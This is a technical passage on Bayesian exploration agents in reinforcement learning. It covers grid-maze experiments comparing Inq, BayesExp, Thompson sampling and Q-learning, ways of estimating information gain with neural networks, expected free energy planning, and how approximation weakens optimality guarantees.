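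A prior can also help by making the agent test the right hypotheses first. *AIXIjs* includes an agent that acts as if the simplest environment it has not ruled out were the true one. In this implementation, "simple" means early in a row-by-row list of the tiles, so the agent checks the tiles near its starting corner first. When the dispenser always gave reward, this agent clearly outperformed a Bayesian reward maximizer with equal weights on all tiles, which often went deep into the maze before searching the area near the start. The simpler-first order worked because the dispenser's tile happened to be early in the list. When the dispenser gave reward with probability 0.75, the same agent stood on the first tile for the entire run, because no number of steps without reward could strictly rule out a dispenser there.

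The effect of the model on reward is less clear. In both accounts, the reward maximizer explores more with the tile model, since it still considers other dispensers possible after finding one. The thesis reports that it earns considerably less than with the location model because it has more to learn, but Aslanides and colleagues write that it performs significantly better because it is less likely to get stuck with a poor option. The experiments do not settle which effect is larger in general.

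### Inq's tests

*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* used the same software to compare Inq with BayesExp and Thompson sampling. The grids had 10 × 10 or 20 × 20 tiles, each with one dispenser that gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75. As in the earlier experiments, the results are averages over 50 runs with a discount factor of 0.99, 600 search samples and a planning horizon of 6.

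The horizon limits Inq to expeditions of at most six steps. There are 21 combinations of length and starting time, so the approximate algorithm runs up to 21 searches for information and one for reward at every step. Excluding longer expeditions lowers the maximum total probability of exploring from 1 to 6/7. The experimenters set Inq's exploration constant $\eta$ to 1 because they found that values of 1 or below worked well.

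In the smaller grid, all three agents performed about equally well. In the larger one, Inq again matched BayesExp, and both beat Thompson sampling. According to the paper, Thompson sampling often draws an environment whose dispenser is too far away for the planner to reach. All plans then look equally good, so the agent moves at random. Inq and BayesExp always have a reason to visit the nearest unexplored tiles.

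A rough count supports this explanation. An agent starting in the corner of a grid without walls can reach 28 tiles in six steps, including its starting tile. That is 28% of the smaller grid but 7% of the larger one, so with equal weights, 93% of Thompson sampling's first draws in the larger grid would put the dispenser more than six steps away, and walls would raise that share.

*AIXIjs* reports another disadvantage of committing to one guess. Thompson sampling walks to the tile where its current guess places the dispenser and waits there until its next draw, although four steps without reward are enough to make a tile very unlikely. In 50 runs on the standard maze, it never found the dispenser before step 50. But it needs less computation per sample, because it plans with one environment instead of the whole mixture. When Aslanides and colleagues gave each agent 100 milliseconds per action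 and a horizon of 10, Thompson sampling came closer to the Bayesian reward maximizer.

Thompson sampling still did better than an agent that explored at random. *AIXIjs* tested Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action without modeling the environment. The Q-learning agent took random actions on 5% of steps. It rarely found the dispenser, and its average reward was still negative after 200 steps.

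The tests of Inq support the claim that its exploration is practical for small classes. They do not show that Inq explores better than BayesExp. They also do not show that either earns more than a Bayesian agent that only maximizes reward, because the comparison did not include one. In these mazes, a reward maximizer already has a good reason to visit new tiles, since any of them might hold the dispenser.

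### What a small grid cannot show

The most important theoretical difference between Inq and BayesExp is in their behavior as the number of steps goes to infinity. A run of a few hundred steps cannot distinguish strong from weak asymptotic optimality, and 200 steps is less than one effective horizon under a discount factor of 0.99. The location model also removes the situation Inq was designed for, in which every action always has some expected information gain, as in the class of all computable environments. Once the agent has found the dispenser, its expected information gain is exactly zero and Inq becomes an ordinary reward maximizer.

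The small classes also give the true environment a high prior weight. In a maze with 64 open tiles, this weight is 1/64, so the factor $1/w(\mu)$ in the theoretical bounds is only 64, whereas it can be enormous under the universal prior. Because the weights are equal, the experiments don't show the long delays that a very low prior weight can cause.

In a grid without traps, an agent can walk back from any mistake and see the same tiles again, which a chatbot in a conversation can't do. When Catt added traps, Inq explored until it fell into one. The paper on Inq notes that good exploration in a grid just means visiting new places. A simple rule that sends the agent to the nearest unvisited tile might do as well, so success in a grid is weak evidence about planning for information in general.

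### Estimating information gain with a neural network

A robot with a camera cannot list its possible environments, but it can train a neural network to predict the next percept from the history and the action. Each setting of the network's parameters $\theta$ then plays the role of an environment, and the agent needs a probability distribution over these settings. In principle, the expected information gain is still the mutual information between the next percept and $\theta$, but no one can compute the exact posterior for a network with millions of parameters.

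One approach replaces it with a simpler distribution, such as an independent bell curve for each weight. This is called variational inference. When new data move the curve for one weight from mean $m$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ to $m'$ and $\sigma'$, the information gain has a simple formula:

$$\ln\frac{\sigma}{\sigma'} + \frac{\sigma'^2 + (m'-m)^2}{2\sigma^2} - \frac12$$

Suppose a weight has mean 0 and variance 1, and a measurement with noise of variance 1 gives the value 2. The mean moves to 1, the variance falls to 1/2, and the information gain is 0.597 nats, or 0.86 bits. The agent can add up the gains over all the weights and use the total as an extra reward. VIME, which Houthooft and colleagues introduced in 2016, uses this method with a Bayesian neural network.

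Assuming that the weights are independent can make the agent overconfident. For example, two weights, $a$ and $b$, each start with mean 0 and variance 1, and the agent measures their sum 99 times, each time with noise of variance 1. It now knows the sum well but still can't tell a large $a$ and small $b$ from the reverse, so the exact variance of $a$ is about 0.5. In the best approximation that treats the weights as independent, by the usual criterion, the variance of $a$ is only 0.01. Measuring $a$ alone would yield 0.29 bits under the exact posterior but 0.007 under the approximation. An agent that relies on the approximation would underrate this measurement by a factor of about 40 and might never make it.

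Another approach trains several networks from different random starting points and measures how much they disagree. This treats the networks as a small environment class with equal weights. The expected gain is the entropy of their average prediction minus the average entropy of their separate predictions. If three networks predict that a lamp will light with probability 0.9 and two predict 0.3, the estimated gain is 0.29 bits. With continuous percepts, the variance of the predictions often replaces this formula. TEXPLORE-VANIR, an early related method that Hester and Stone introduced in 2012, measures disagreement among decision trees.

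Disagreement should protect the agent from noise if the networks are well trained. If all five predict heads with probability 0.5 for a fair coin, the estimated gain is zero. But networks trained on only a few flips may have fitted chance patterns. If two predict heads with probability 0.9, one with 0.5 and two with 0.1, the estimate is 0.42 bits, although there is nothing to learn about the coin. More flips should bring the predictions together, but the agent may meet new sources of noise faster than its networks can adapt to them.

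An older method, which needs less computation, rewards the agent for prediction errors whether they come from ignorance or from noise. It has the same weakness as Shannon-KSA, and researchers call the result the "noisy-TV problem".

### Planning when beliefs are approximate

Planning for information is difficult in a learned model, as in the grid, because the number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length. In *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, de Vries, Nuijten and colleagues (2025) propose treating planning as approximate inference. They work within active inference, a theory in which agents perceive and act so as to minimize a bound on surprise. They want a planner that gives a usable answer even if a designer interrupts it, which conventional search does not easily provide.

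Their agent scores a plan $u$ by its expected free energy, where lower is better. With $x$ for future states, $y$ for observations and $\theta$ for unknown parameters, it is

$$G(u) = \underbrace{\text{KL}\big(q(x\mid u)\,\|\,\hat p(x)\big)}_{\text{risk}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\text{Ent}(q(y\mid x))\big]}_{\text{ambiguity}} - \underbrace{I(y;\theta\mid x)}_{\text{novelty}}$$

The distribution $\hat p$ describes the states the agent prefers, $q$ is its approximate prediction, and $I$ is mutual information. Risk is high when a plan leads away from preferred states. Ambiguity penalizes observations that are hard to predict, and novelty rewards observations informative about the parameters.

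de Vries and colleagues write that expected free energy without the risk term reduces to choosing experiments purely for information, which would make the agent resemble KL-KSA. A short derivation shows that this depends on the version. If the posteriors are exact, novelty equals $\text{Ent}(y\mid x) - \text{Ent}(y\mid x,\theta)$, so ambiguity minus novelty is $\text{Ent}(y\mid x,\theta)$. This is the expected noise. Take the earlier choice between a sensor that is right 90% of the time, a four-sided die and a dead button, and treat the sensor's unknown bit as the parameter. The scores are 0.469, 2 and 0 bits, so the agent would press the dead button.

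The paper also gives a version in which the agent has preferences about observations instead of states. The information terms then add up to $-I(y; x,\theta)$, minus the information an observation provides about states and parameters together. This version does match KL-KSA when the agent has no preference between observations, and the agent would read the sensor.

The paper's main theorem adds a term for the cost of approximation. The probability of choosing a plan is proportional to

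$$\exp\big(-P(u) - G(u) - B(u)\big)$$

where $P(u)$ expresses a prior preference among plans and $B(u)$ is the KL divergence of the agent's approximate beliefs from the ideal Bayesian ones. The agent thus tends to avoid plans whose results it can't represent well. Suppose two plans have the same $P$, and the first has a $G$ that is lower by 1 natural unit but a $B$ that is higher by 2. The agent then chooses the first plan only 27% of the time.

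De Vries and colleagues call such agents Bayes-optimal planners for a given set of constraints, meaning that they make good use of limited computation. This does not imply that the agents' beliefs converge to the truth, and the extra term may steer an agent away from the situations where its approximation most needs correction.

### Which guarantees an approximation loses

The proofs for KL-KSA and Inq rely on exact Bayesian updating, for example to show that the weight of the true environment never approaches zero. Rounding in ordinary computer arithmetic can break this result. A footnote in *AIXIjs* points out that the agent stuck on the first tile would eventually move on, because the computer would round the tile's shrinking weight down to zero. Each step without reward divides the odds by 4, and the smallest positive number in standard JavaScript arithmetic is $2^{-1074}$, so this takes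 roughly 540 steps. The rounding error would help in this case, but if the true environment's weight were rounded to zero after an unlucky run, no later evidence could restore it.

If a network has continuous weights, the prior spreads its probability over a continuous range of settings, so any single setting, including the true one, has probability zero. Bounds that contain $1/w(\mu)$ are then infinite, so they guarantee nothing even if the agent updates perfectly. The total information can also be infinite. For one unknown number with variance 1, measured with noise of variance 1, the expected gain from $n$ measurements is $\frac12\log_2(n+1)$ bits. This is about 10 bits after a million measurements and 20 after a trillion, and it grows without limit. The agent may still learn to predict well, as Laplace's rule does for a lamp, but proving this would require a different method. *A Strongly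 Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* leaves the extension of Inq to continuous classes for future work.

Approximate updating can also produce endless information gain. Suppose a program estimates the chance of heads by moving its estimate a tenth of the way toward each new result. Starting from 0.5, a flip of a fair coin moves the estimate to 0.55 or 0.45, and the KL divergence between the new and old predictions is 0.007 bits. The estimate never settles, so an agent that counts these changes as learning can keep recording information gain from the coin forever. Exact updating from a prior with finite entropy would rule this out.

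Neural networks can also agree on a wrong prediction, and this error is harder to notice. In the exact theory, low expected information gain implies accurate predictions only because the true environment is in the agent's model class. A set of five neural networks may not include anything like the true environment. If all five wrongly predict that an untested lever does nothing, their disagreement is zero, and an agent guided by disagreement has no reason to pull the lever. The networks' shared assumptions then act like a dogmatic prior, even though no one chose them as a prior. An agent that explores at random, as AIQI does, would still pull the lever from time to time.
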